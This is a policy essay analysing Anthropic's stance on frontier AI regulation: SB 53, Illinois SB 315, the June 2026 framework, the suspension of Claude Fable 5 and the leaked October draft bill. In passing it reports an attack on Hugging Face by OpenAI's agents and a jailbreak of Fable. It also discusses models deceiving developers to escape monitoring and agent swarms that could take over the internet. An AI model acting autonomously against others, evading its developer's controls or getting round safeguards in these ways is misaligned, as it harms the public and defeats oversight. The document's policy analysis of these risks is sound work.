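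Only five months after the January essay, he proposed compulsory outside testing for biological risk and the other main dangers. His earlier reluctance is easier to defend for the risk of models escaping human control than for biological risk, because the evidence was weaker and nobody had a countermeasure as well tested as a classifier. But he conceded in June that the policies then taking shape were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. If so, the wait was too long for at least some of the dangers.

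### What disclosure brings to light

The argument for waiting depends on disclosure laws producing the right evidence, and their first year was not encouraging. California officials said that even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report.

New York's original bill might well have required OpenAI to report the attack. According to the San Francisco Public Press, incidents were reportable if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and the examples included a model acting on its own without a user's request. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack raised that risk, but it would have had to make that case to the state within three days. Clark had called parts of the bill too broad, including its definition of a safety incident.

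Late changes to SB 53 also hid some of the evidence most relevant to what Anthropic's leaders fear. They worry about AI systems that build their successors, and companies do that work internally, often with models the public has never seen. Under SB 53, the state receives only confidential summaries of the risks from models in internal use. The state's emergency office may learn something from these summaries, but scientists, journalists and legislators in other states will not. A thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards, and the developer would not have to tell the state until somebody was hurt.

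Disclosure also lets the company choose what outsiders see. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came from examples that the company had left out of its public report. An auditor with access to the company's files can find such omissions, so losing the audits weakened SB 53 more than the smaller fines did.

The new laws seem to have contributed little to the evidence that changed Amodei's mind in the spring of 2026. He cited Mythos, a model built by his own company, Anthropic, which had published detailed system cards for years before any law required them. The laws could do more in future if a dangerous model belongs to a company that would prefer to keep quiet about it.

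### What SB 53 asked that companies were not already doing

Supporters of California's SB 53 acknowledged that it would change little for careful companies. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill would codify voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Anthropic said much the same when it endorsed the bill, and again when it explained how it would comply.

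The law added some duties, including the incident reports and the summaries for the emergency office, but its main contribution was to make companies' existing promises legally binding. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that companies would have to follow their safety policies, and that some had seemed to ignore their voluntary ones. Anthropic argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning these practices as competition grew. This is a benefit in an industry where companies gain by cutting corners. The law is most useful against a developer that is tempted to break good promises it has already made, and least useful against one that never made any.

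Anthropic's compliance with SB 53 shows how much freedom the law leaves developers. The law requires the company to follow its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy remains voluntary and describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes further than the law. Anthropic was open about this arrangement, and there is nothing improper in it. But a developer can put its modest promises in the binding document and its ambitious ones in the voluntary document, and the state can fine it only for breaking promises in the binding one.

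### The defenders' replies

The proposed federal ban on state AI laws explains less about Anthropic's requests than it first appears to. Anthropic's defenders can say that the ban was the law worth worrying about in 2025, since it would have stopped states from passing any AI law, strict or mild. Amodei opposed it in a national newspaper while the president's party was trying to pass it, and the December order showed that the threat was serious. But the Senate had already killed the ban when Anthropic published its framework. And if mild state laws were meant to placate Washington, they failed, because Trump signed the December order against them less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53. In its October 2026 draft, Anthropic itself proposed federal language on overriding state laws.

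Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, which sponsored SB 53, also decided after 2024 to ask for less, and they are not fronts for Anthropic. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the same shift from liability to transparency in bills in California, New York and Michigan, and attributed it partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Critics within the safety movement who blame Anthropic for weak requests in 2025 need to explain why campaign groups with no models to sell made similar ones. The most likely explanation is that they had all watched Newsom veto the stronger bill.

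Their most important claim is that a first law makes a second one easier to pass. Amodei wrote in December 2026 that after SB 53, Anthropic backed progressively stronger bills in other states. Terms.Law (2026), an analysis by a California lawyer, calls this a ratchet in which each state sets a higher standard, with New York, Illinois and Massachusetts following California.

New York does not fit the pattern, and it shows that a model law can weaken stronger bills as easily as it can strengthen weaker ones. The state's legislature had already passed a stronger bill than California's, and SB 53 gave Hochul a ready-made text for weakening it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) adds that the New York bill also lost an audit requirement during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

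In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing Illinois bills on who should be held responsible for a catastrophe caused by AI (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Both companies then endorsed a third bill, SB 315, which kept the transparency rules of California and New York and added annual independent audits. Trade groups opposed it, including one tied to Andreessen Horowitz, but the Illinois House passed it unanimously and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* judged SB 315 "meaningfully stronger" than earlier laws and not especially burdensome. It also argued that every such state law raises the standard an eventual federal law would have to meet.

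Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also requires developers to give staff better internal channels for raising concerns, and reserves AI regulation to the state so that cities cannot add their own rules. It is the strongest frontier AI safety law any American state has enacted, so state requirements did become stricter within a year of SB 53.

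SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required yearly audits and banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Illinois brought back the audits but not the ban. Its auditors check whether a developer has followed its own safety plan, but they cannot fail a plan for being weak. By the time Pritzker signed the law, Anthropic had already begun asking Congress for tests that a model could fail.

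## The June 2026 proposal for mandatory testing and power to block releases

Anthropic published the proposal on June 10, 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". His main evidence was that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April, had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. He took this as proof that AI models now mattered to national security.

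He wanted lawmakers to regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American civil aviation. Like airplanes, the models would have to be tested and audited, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that did not meet "high standards of safety". The company published a detailed proposal with the essay and promised to spend substantial money supporting it.

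### What developers would have to do

Anthropic (2026) wrote this proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, mainly for the US federal government. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the developers covered. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, feared that the low threshold would cause an outcry, although the revenue and spending tests exclude small companies.

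Developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Mowshowitz approved of these four but wanted a catch-all for unforeseen dangers. Amodei has reason to agree, since he complains in the same essay that Anthropic's own fixed lists had missed some of the biggest risks. The framework allows the list to change but does not say who would change it.

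Besides the safety plans and system cards that state laws already required, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to start hiring an independent evaluator with no financial stake in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, get access to the company's most capable models and publish a review. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets, but the company could not otherwise restrict the review. Anthropic expected some companies to shop around for a lenient evaluator, so it suggested that government agencies rate the evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones at random.

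The proposal added security duties, which CSIS had found missing from Anthropic's 2025 framework. Developers would have to protect their models against outside thieves and their own staff, and test those defences regularly. They would have 15 days to report serious incidents, as under California's SB 53, but the reports would not be public. The theft of a model's weights would count as a serious incident in itself, whereas under SB 53 it counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring would also count, if the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

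Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue, though Anthropic suggested no rate. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, so even a 1% fine would be $650 million, far above SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The penalties would cover skipped evaluations, missing plans, unreported incidents and false statements. Anthropic did not list a company's failure to follow its own plan, though the company would have to certify its compliance every year and could be fined for certifying falsely.

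Anthropic also said that Congress should override state laws only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and only for the functions that the federal law took over. Complying with the federal law would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law, a position that Amodei repeated in November.

The condition depends on what Congress has enacted, but the outside evaluations could begin up to six months later, so state duties might lapse before the federal ones started. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned of a similar gap in a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed eight days before Anthropic proposed its own. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's text provision by provision.

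The second half of Anthropic's document concerns attacks made with any AI model, including models from companies too small for the rules to cover. It asks governments to make companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders and customers, to build systems that detect new pathogens early, and to stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers. It offers only directions for further study on defending against loss of control and automated research. Mowshowitz, who considers these the biggest risks, called that "very disappointing".

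### Whether this is licensing

People with otherwise very different views have described the proposal as licensing. Mowshowitz called Amodei's request a "prior restraint licensing regime" for models above a certain level of computing power. David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's AI adviser, called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Kahn answered that most people are glad somebody licenses drivers.

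Amodei's comparison with aviation helps settle the question. An aircraft maker may not sell a new airliner until the FAA has certified the design. The FAA publishes its standards beforehand, and the maker must show that the aircraft meets them. If the evidence is inconclusive, the aircraft stays on the ground. The FAA can also ground a type it has already certified, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes.

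Amodei's essay reads as if he wanted both powers, but the framework offers only a version of the second. A developer would test its own model, publish a system card and start selling. No outsider would have to examine the model first, because the evaluator reviews the company's latest six-monthly risk report and has no fixed role in any particular release. The agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

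- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found that the models as deployed posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. The government could therefore block releases without a licensing system for developers, who would not need approval to release a model unless the government found grounds to step in. Anthropic mentions licences only for evaluators.

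METR's October 2026 review found Anthropic's risk report inadequate but judged the risk probably low. Under the framework, that review would give the agency no grounds to act, because METR had not found a significant risk. A rule like the FAA's, by contrast, would make a developer wait if its evidence could not rule out the danger.

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project welcomed the power to block releases but objected that Anthropic had listed it only as a "possible approach" and that the regulator could not set minimum standards. The proposal's text supports both objections. Anthropic divided its enforcement ideas into "recommended" provisions and "possible approaches" and put everything about blocking in the second group, so a government could adopt every recommended provision and still be unable to block a release. Anthropic also usually writes "block or deter", and a fine would be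 enough to deter.

His second objection matters more. The fourth violation resembles SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous models, but the company and an evaluator, not the government, would decide how much risk is "significant". Anthropic offered lawmakers a choice of safeguards against overreach. One would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Another would make it go to court for every remedy, a requirement the company later included in its October draft bill.

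Khan considered Anthropic's plan "a sharply different answer" from OpenAI's because OpenAI's evaluator could not block anything. The two plans are closer than that suggests, because Anthropic's also left something out. It included the power to block releases but, unlike OpenAI's, did not require an outside check before release.

| | Outside check before release | Power to stop a model | Dangers covered |
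|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | Compulsory, and approval is required | Yes, before or after release | Safety of the whole aircraft |
| Trump's executive order, June 2 | Voluntary, with government access for up to 30 days | None | Hacking |
| OpenAI's framework, June 2 | Compulsory, but the developer may release if the agency misses its deadline | None | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment, self-improving AI |
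| Anthropic's framework, June 10 | None required; outside reviews at regular intervals | Optional, and only after a violation | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research |

A law combining the two companies' proposals would come close to licensing, which Amodei had also described to the Senate in 2023. Stuart Russell, who testified beside him that day, still wanted licensing. According to AInauten's *Stuart Russell fordert KI-Lizenzen vor dem Chernobyl-Moment der Frontier-Modelle*, a summary of his June 17 Guardian column, Russell called for licences and minimum safety standards before anyone builds or releases a frontier system, and he too used aircraft as a comparison.

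There is a reasonable case against requiring proof of safety before release. The FAA can certify aircraft because engineers know what makes them safe, whereas Khan points out that nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improvement. A regulator that demanded proof would either block every release or accept weak evidence. But the same difficulty affects Anthropic's fourth violation, since an evaluator who cannot measure a risk is unlikely to find it significant, and under Anthropic's rules the release goes ahead when the risk is unknown.

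### Training and internal use

Mowshowitz also complained that the proposals "entirely ignore" the models that companies build and use internally, which is an overstatement. The risk reports would have to cover any internal model that was substantially riskier than those on sale, the evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models, and the security rules would apply to the whole development process. The public would also learn more about internal risks than it does under SB 53, which keeps its summaries of them confidential.

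He is right about enforcement, though. The remedies concern the "deployment" of models. Anthropic sometimes uses that word to include internal use, so an agency might argue that it could fine a company for running a dangerous model internally, but the framework does not say so. No remedy would let the agency stop a training run. Automated AI research, one of the four dangers, takes place almost entirely inside the companies, so the government would have the least power over the danger that Anthropic says could accelerate all the others.

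Others noticed the same weakness in June. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that a company's own staff could misuse unreleased models, or the models could leak to adversaries. She suggested regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argued that rules focused on release would miss some of the most serious future risks. Anthropic's six-monthly reports partly meet Toner's suggestion, and the company accepted that they might need to become more frequent if progress sped up.

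### The executive order and the first blocked model

On June 2, eight days before Amodei's essay, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

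Anthropic asked for mandatory rules, three more categories of danger, outside evaluators, large fines and some power to block releases. Axios judged that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Anthropic likewise wrote in a summary of the proposals that the power it wanted went beyond existing proposals in Congress. But Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act was stricter in one important respect, because it required testing before deployment.

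Two days after the essay, the administration blocked a model without using any of these procedures. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. On June 12, the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it switched off both models for everyone.

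In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said that this process did not meet that standard.

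The technology analyst Evans (2026), in *28 June 2026*, found it funny that Anthropic and the safety activists had spent years asking for restrictions and then, when the restrictions came, said "no! Not like that!" This is less convincing as an argument. Anthropic had published its safeguards against arbitrary decisions two days before it needed them, and a person can consistently support restrictions and object to arbitrary enforcement.

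Under the framework, the agency would probably have found no violation and Fable would have stayed on sale, because it had been through thousands of hours of testing by Anthropic, the American and British governments and private organisations. That looks like the right result. But the framework would have worked less well if the jailbreak had been serious and the government had discovered it a month after the last risk report. Under Anthropic's strictest option, the agency could not have acted on its own judgment and would have had to wait for the company or an evaluator to agree. Anthropic did suggest faster remedies for "imminent" catastrophic risks, but Mowshowitz pointed out that the administration had just treated Fable as an imminent risk when it was not.

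The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. By then the administration had also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Under the terms that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave for Anthropic's release, quoted in AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its future models. The administration thus gained some influence over later releases without a published standard or a statute. This outcome supported Anthropic's proposal better than any argument in Amodei's essay, since a law would at least have bound the officials too.

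### Was Mythos the evidence that Anthropic had been waiting for?

The argument for waiting was that lawmakers should regulate once the nature of a danger was clear. Mythos meets that test well for hacking. Anthropic discovered a specific ability before anybody used it to cause a disaster, which suggested the obvious rule of testing for that ability. The discovery also showed how much depended on one company's restraint. ARI's *After Mythos* praised Anthropic for withholding the model but warned policymakers not to assume that other developers would do the same.

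Mythos provides much less evidence about the other three dangers. Anthropic already had strong measurements on biological weapons in mid-2025. In June 2026, Amodei was still relying on forecasts for loss of control and automated research, so rules on those two were premature by the standard he had applied in 2025. He was probably right to include them anyway, which suggests the old standard was too demanding.

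Anthropic also dropped its other reason for waiting, that testing was immature. In June 2026 it acknowledged that a mature system of independent evaluation "does not yet exist", but proposed making evaluation compulsory within six months of a law's passage. It wrote that "the cost of waiting for perfect policy is having none during a critical period", an argument that supporters of SB 1047 could have made in 2024.

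A simple calculation suggests that Mythos changed the politics more than it changed Amodei's view of the danger. Suppose a model like Mythos was 80% likely to appear by spring 2026 if Amodei's picture of AI was right, and 20% likely if it was wrong. A legislator who had given his picture a 30% chance of being right should raise that to about 63%. Amodei, if he had been 90% sure, should move only to about 97%, because he already largely expected such a model.

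He more or less says this at the end of the essay, where he describes a "window of opportunity" in which evidence of the risks and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually open to action. If so, the main change between 2025 and 2026 was in what others would accept. That is a reasonable ground for asking for more, but it is different from having learned what a good law should contain.

Amodei did not use the opportunity to sound more alarmed. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, complained that Amodei was "back to softpedaling" and had buried one line about loss of control in an essay on many other subjects. The complaint is unfair in detail, since Amodei also wrote that misbehaving AI could in extreme cases threaten humanity, but the essay does spend far more space on jobs, drug approvals and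 geopolitics. Mowshowitz thought the essay's policies were useful but considered it a step back in candour.

### Nuclear material, and the rules left for later

Amodei ended his discussion of regulation by saying that stronger measures might be necessary, "perhaps relatively soon". He said the most powerful systems could come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, and threaten humanity as a whole. But he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves", and compared the situation to 2024, when the measures he was now proposing would have been difficult to apply.

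This is the earlier argument for waiting, now applied to the next level of regulation. It is stronger this time because Amodei wants governments to prepare to respond faster, and because outside evaluators would give them better evidence than company disclosures can. But in a footnote he names severe biological risks as the danger he has in mind, and explains that they may be much harder to manage than hacking because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the death toll could be much greater. He expected this danger to follow soon after Mythos, and had warned senators about it in 2023.

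The timing is still difficult. If Congress had passed the framework within a year, by June 2027, the first outside evaluations might have begun as late as December 2027, in the middle of the period when Amodei expects powerful AI. A second law, started after that and passed just as quickly, would come at the end of 2028, after that period.

The comparison also implies regulating AI before its release. American law requires a company to have a licence to possess plutonium, even if it never sells any. An equivalent rule for AI would apply to training and internal use, where the framework gives the government no clear power to intervene. Kahn, who thinks the analogy is apt, noted that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on making and moving nuclear material.

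Amodei could have asked for conditional versions of the stronger rules now. For example, if evaluators found a model able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the agency would gain the power to require approval before any developer trained a more capable one. Until then, the clause would barely affect the industry. It might set the wrong trigger, which is Amodei's usual worry about rules written early, but Congress could correct a trigger more quickly than it could write a licensing law in an emergency. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy had used conditional rules like this since 2023.

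## The leaked federal bill of October 2026

After June, federal policymakers wanted to know what Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would look like as a bill, so the company drafted one and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. It had three unnamed sources for the lobbying, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and that Congress should act on them.

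The document is 37 pages long and, according to a note in it, was last edited on September 29. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, points out that it never mentions Anthropic, that its findings section is empty, and that its penalty amounts are bracketed or left blank. Rijo could not establish who wrote it, but The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had confirmed on the day of the leak that it was circulating the draft. Though unfinished, the draft is good evidence of what the company would accept, because writing a bill meant settling points that the framework had left to lawmakers as options.

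### From evaluation to court order

The draft would make the Commerce Department the regulator of frontier AI. It uses the framework's thresholds of 10^25 training operations and $500 million in revenue. A dangerous model would go through five steps before anyone could stop it:

1. An outside evaluator registers with the department. It certifies its own fitness for the job, and the developer may pay it as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
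2. The evaluator assesses the developer and its models every 180 days. If it finds an "imminent enumerated risk", it must tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department petitions a federal court in Washington. It must make its own detailed case that the model is dangerous, separate from anything the evaluator has said.
4. The court decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It must also consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, to users and to the public.
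5. If the department wins, the court can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

American judges usually give some weight to an agency's technical findings, such as those on reactor safety. Under the draft, the judge would have to decide afresh what a model can do, in a dispute between the company that built it and the officials who fear it.

The court could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The framework included a fourth danger, automated AI research, but the court could not block a model on that ground. The framework would also have let an agency ban further releases by a developer that skipped its evaluations or hired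 an unqualified evaluator, while the draft would not let the court block a model for either reason.

The draft would override state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation for AI developers. Hashim lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the laws it would override, all of which Anthropic had supported. States would keep their laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection, but their legislatures and courts would lose the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. The draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

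### A dangerous model and no attacker

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model already on sale could plausibly guide a biology graduate through making a lethal pathogen, despite the developer's safeguards. The authorities know of nobody planning an attack.

Most of the draft's trigger is easy to meet. A pathogen could kill far more than 50 people, the evaluator has foreseen the danger, and biological weapons are on the list. The difficulty is the word "imminent". If the evaluator read it in its everyday sense, it would probably decide that it did not owe the department a 72-hour report. An official who learned of the finding anyway would have to persuade a judge that mass death was imminent, while the developer's lawyers pointed out that the model had been on sale for weeks and nobody had used it that way. The department would probably not file the petition, and the model would stay on sale.

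The government's one good argument would be that the trigger concerns an imminent *risk*, which arguably exists from the day the model goes on sale, even if an attack is years away. A judge might accept this but would owe the department no deference on the trigger's meaning, so officials could not rely on the argument.

Under the June framework, the evaluator would only need to find that the model posed a "significant risk" despite its safeguards. The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on the developer's next models or, in an extreme case, limits on the evaluated model. Anthropic's June text mentions imminence among its optional safeguards against overreach. If lawmakers chose to make the agency sue for every remedy, an imminent danger could justify a provisional order or a faster lawsuit. The October bill would instead make imminence a condition for stopping a model at all.

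In 2024, Anthropic accepted imminent catastrophic risk as one of a few grounds on which California could act before harm occurred. Its 2026 draft would have let the government stop a model only on that ground, the narrowest of them.

Imminence is an especially poor test for biological weapons. Attackers hide their plans, so by the time the authorities can show that an attack is close, the attacker may already have the instructions, and suspending the model will not take them back. The test works better for hacking or for AI agents that have already escaped their controls, because the misbehaviour is visible. But Amodei had warned in September that a swarm of agents might soon be able to take over the entire internet, and such a swarm could do much of its damage before a judge had read the petition.

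### The FRONTIER Act

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced that bill in late July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that Trahan agreed to support an earlier version partly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

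The official text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires evaluators to hold a licence from the Commerce Department. To get one, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods, and the department must find every part of its plan adequate. The department must revoke the licence if models that the evaluator has verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the evaluator found the fault and the developer ignored its advice. A lenient evaluator could therefore lose its whole business, whereas under Anthropic's draft a reputation for leniency might bring in clients.

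The FRONTIER Act also contains a safety standard, which Anthropic's draft lacks. Evaluators must judge whether a developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The department must set minimum requirements for safety plans within 180 days of passage and review them at least once a year. Outside assessments also cover models that developers use only internally.

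The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's deployment, or even its development, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The bill defines that phrase as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm above the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. A present risk would therefore be enough even if no attack were near, so the model in the example would probably qualify.

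| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Licensing, ratings and random assignment suggested | Register and certify themselves | Need a licence, which they can lose |
| Ground for stopping a model | A significant risk, or failures in evaluation | A foreseeable, imminent risk | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
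| Who decides | An agency or a court, as lawmakers choose | A court, without deference | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Standards the regulator can set | Possible, with safeguards against overreach | None for evaluators or for safe models | For safety plans, evaluators and assessments |
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| State laws on frontier safety | Overridden only by a strong federal law | Overridden | Overridden |

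The draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act on some points. Hashim, who wrote the harshest newspaper-style critique of the draft, credits it with good rules on company security and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention automated research. On security, the Act asks developers to explain in their safety plans how they protect unreleased model weights, much less than the full security programme Anthropic proposed in June.

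The July bill also reaches fewer companies. Its computing threshold is ten times higher, and only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator. The department may raise these thresholds but not lower them, so a dangerous model that was cheap to train could escape the law. The first assessments might not begin until a year after the department licensed its first evaluator, whereas the June framework would have started them within six months of passage. The safety standard also has a weakness, because a developer that expected its model to cure cancer could use that benefit to justify a good deal of risk to everyone else. The advocacy group ARI titled its assessment *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

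The leaked bill weakens the argument that Anthropic asked for as much as could pass. Three Republicans had sponsored a bill with licensed evaluators and emergency orders two months before Anthropic last edited its draft. A bill with sponsors is still far from becoming law, and the Republicans gave their support in exchange for overriding state safety laws. But Anthropic's draft would also have overridden those laws, in exchange for weaker federal powers. By early December, Trahan had revised the bill so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws, though the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

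### What the critics objected to

Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued that if evaluators need no licence and meet no standard, they will compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The main problem is that the draft has no safeguard against this, not that developers pay the evaluators, since the FRONTIER Act also lets companies pay the auditors who check whether they have followed their plans. Anthropic had itself warned of this danger in June.

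Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He noticed that it requires the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. A judge would still hear about the second harm, because the department could not win without proving a risk of mass death or enormous damage. But once the department has proved that risk, the draft lists reasons for the judge to refuse an order and does not require the judge to give ten million possible deaths more weight than 51.

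Calvin's most serious claim was that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to restrict a frontier model. His case is strong where the states are concerned. At present a state attorney general can ask a court to stop conduct that threatens irreparable harm, and a legislature can pass a law giving officials more power. The draft would bar both when the reason was catastrophic risk. California was already studying one such power, a "kill switch" for frontier AI, and Rijo's site reported that Newsom had set a November 16 deadline for the study.

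Whether the claim holds for the federal government depends on how courts would read the draft. In June the administration had used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan 2026) examines the legal basis for that unprecedented order. If the draft's bar on action by other agencies covered export controls, it would have removed the only power the federal government had ever used to stop a frontier model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says the draft would not have removed that power.

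Hashim objected that the bill was too rigid. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and the states could no longer fill the gap, so every improvement would need another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, said that a law that overrides state safety rules should at least create federal rules that can evolve. This objection is especially awkward for Anthropic because its main argument against early legislation for two years had been that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Its own draft would have fixed the rules and barred the regulator from changing them.

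### Anthropic's replies

Cimino answered on X within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his reply. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language and said that it did not include everything the company would like to see in law. He wrote that some of Amodei's September proposals for pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy.

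He promised to revise the preemption language to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He explained that the draft overrode state laws because some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI bill that did not constrain the states. That is a reasonable political judgment, but Anthropic had offered to accept preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal law, and Mowshowitz pointed out that the draft was not one.

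Cimino said the blocking power was meant to let Commerce ask a court to stop a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", backed by an evaluator's assessment. That describes the June framework fairly well and fits the model in the example exactly, but it leaves out the draft's requirement that the danger be imminent. Either the drafters had narrowed the power further than Cimino realised, or he was giving a gentler account of it. He conceded that too high a bar would leave the power unused in a real emergency.

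Cimino compared the procedure to the way American law handles urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals, but the comparison gives him little support. Mowshowitz notes that federal workplace inspectors can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Workplace law also counts a danger as imminent if it could kill someone before ordinary enforcement removes it, and the law on toxic chemicals measures imminence against the time it takes to write a rule. Both tests depend on there being slower rules for dangers that can wait. Under Anthropic's draft there would be no safety standard behind the emergency power, so nothing would cover a danger that was grave but not imminent.

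Cimino defended the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion as coming from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. California uses those figures to determine which dangers a company must write about and report, while the draft uses them to determine when the government may step in. A threshold that is sensible for paperwork may be too high for government intervention. California's definition also requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, but not an imminent one.

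Mowshowitz accepted that the company might improve the details, but thought it had missed the main point. He argued that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to "take it down first and we argue about it later", with a quick challenge in court. He also argued that a bill sent to Congress shows what a company would settle for. In his view, lawmakers rarely strengthen a bill proposed by the industry it would regulate, and opponents would have treated Anthropic's text as the most that even the safety-minded company wanted.

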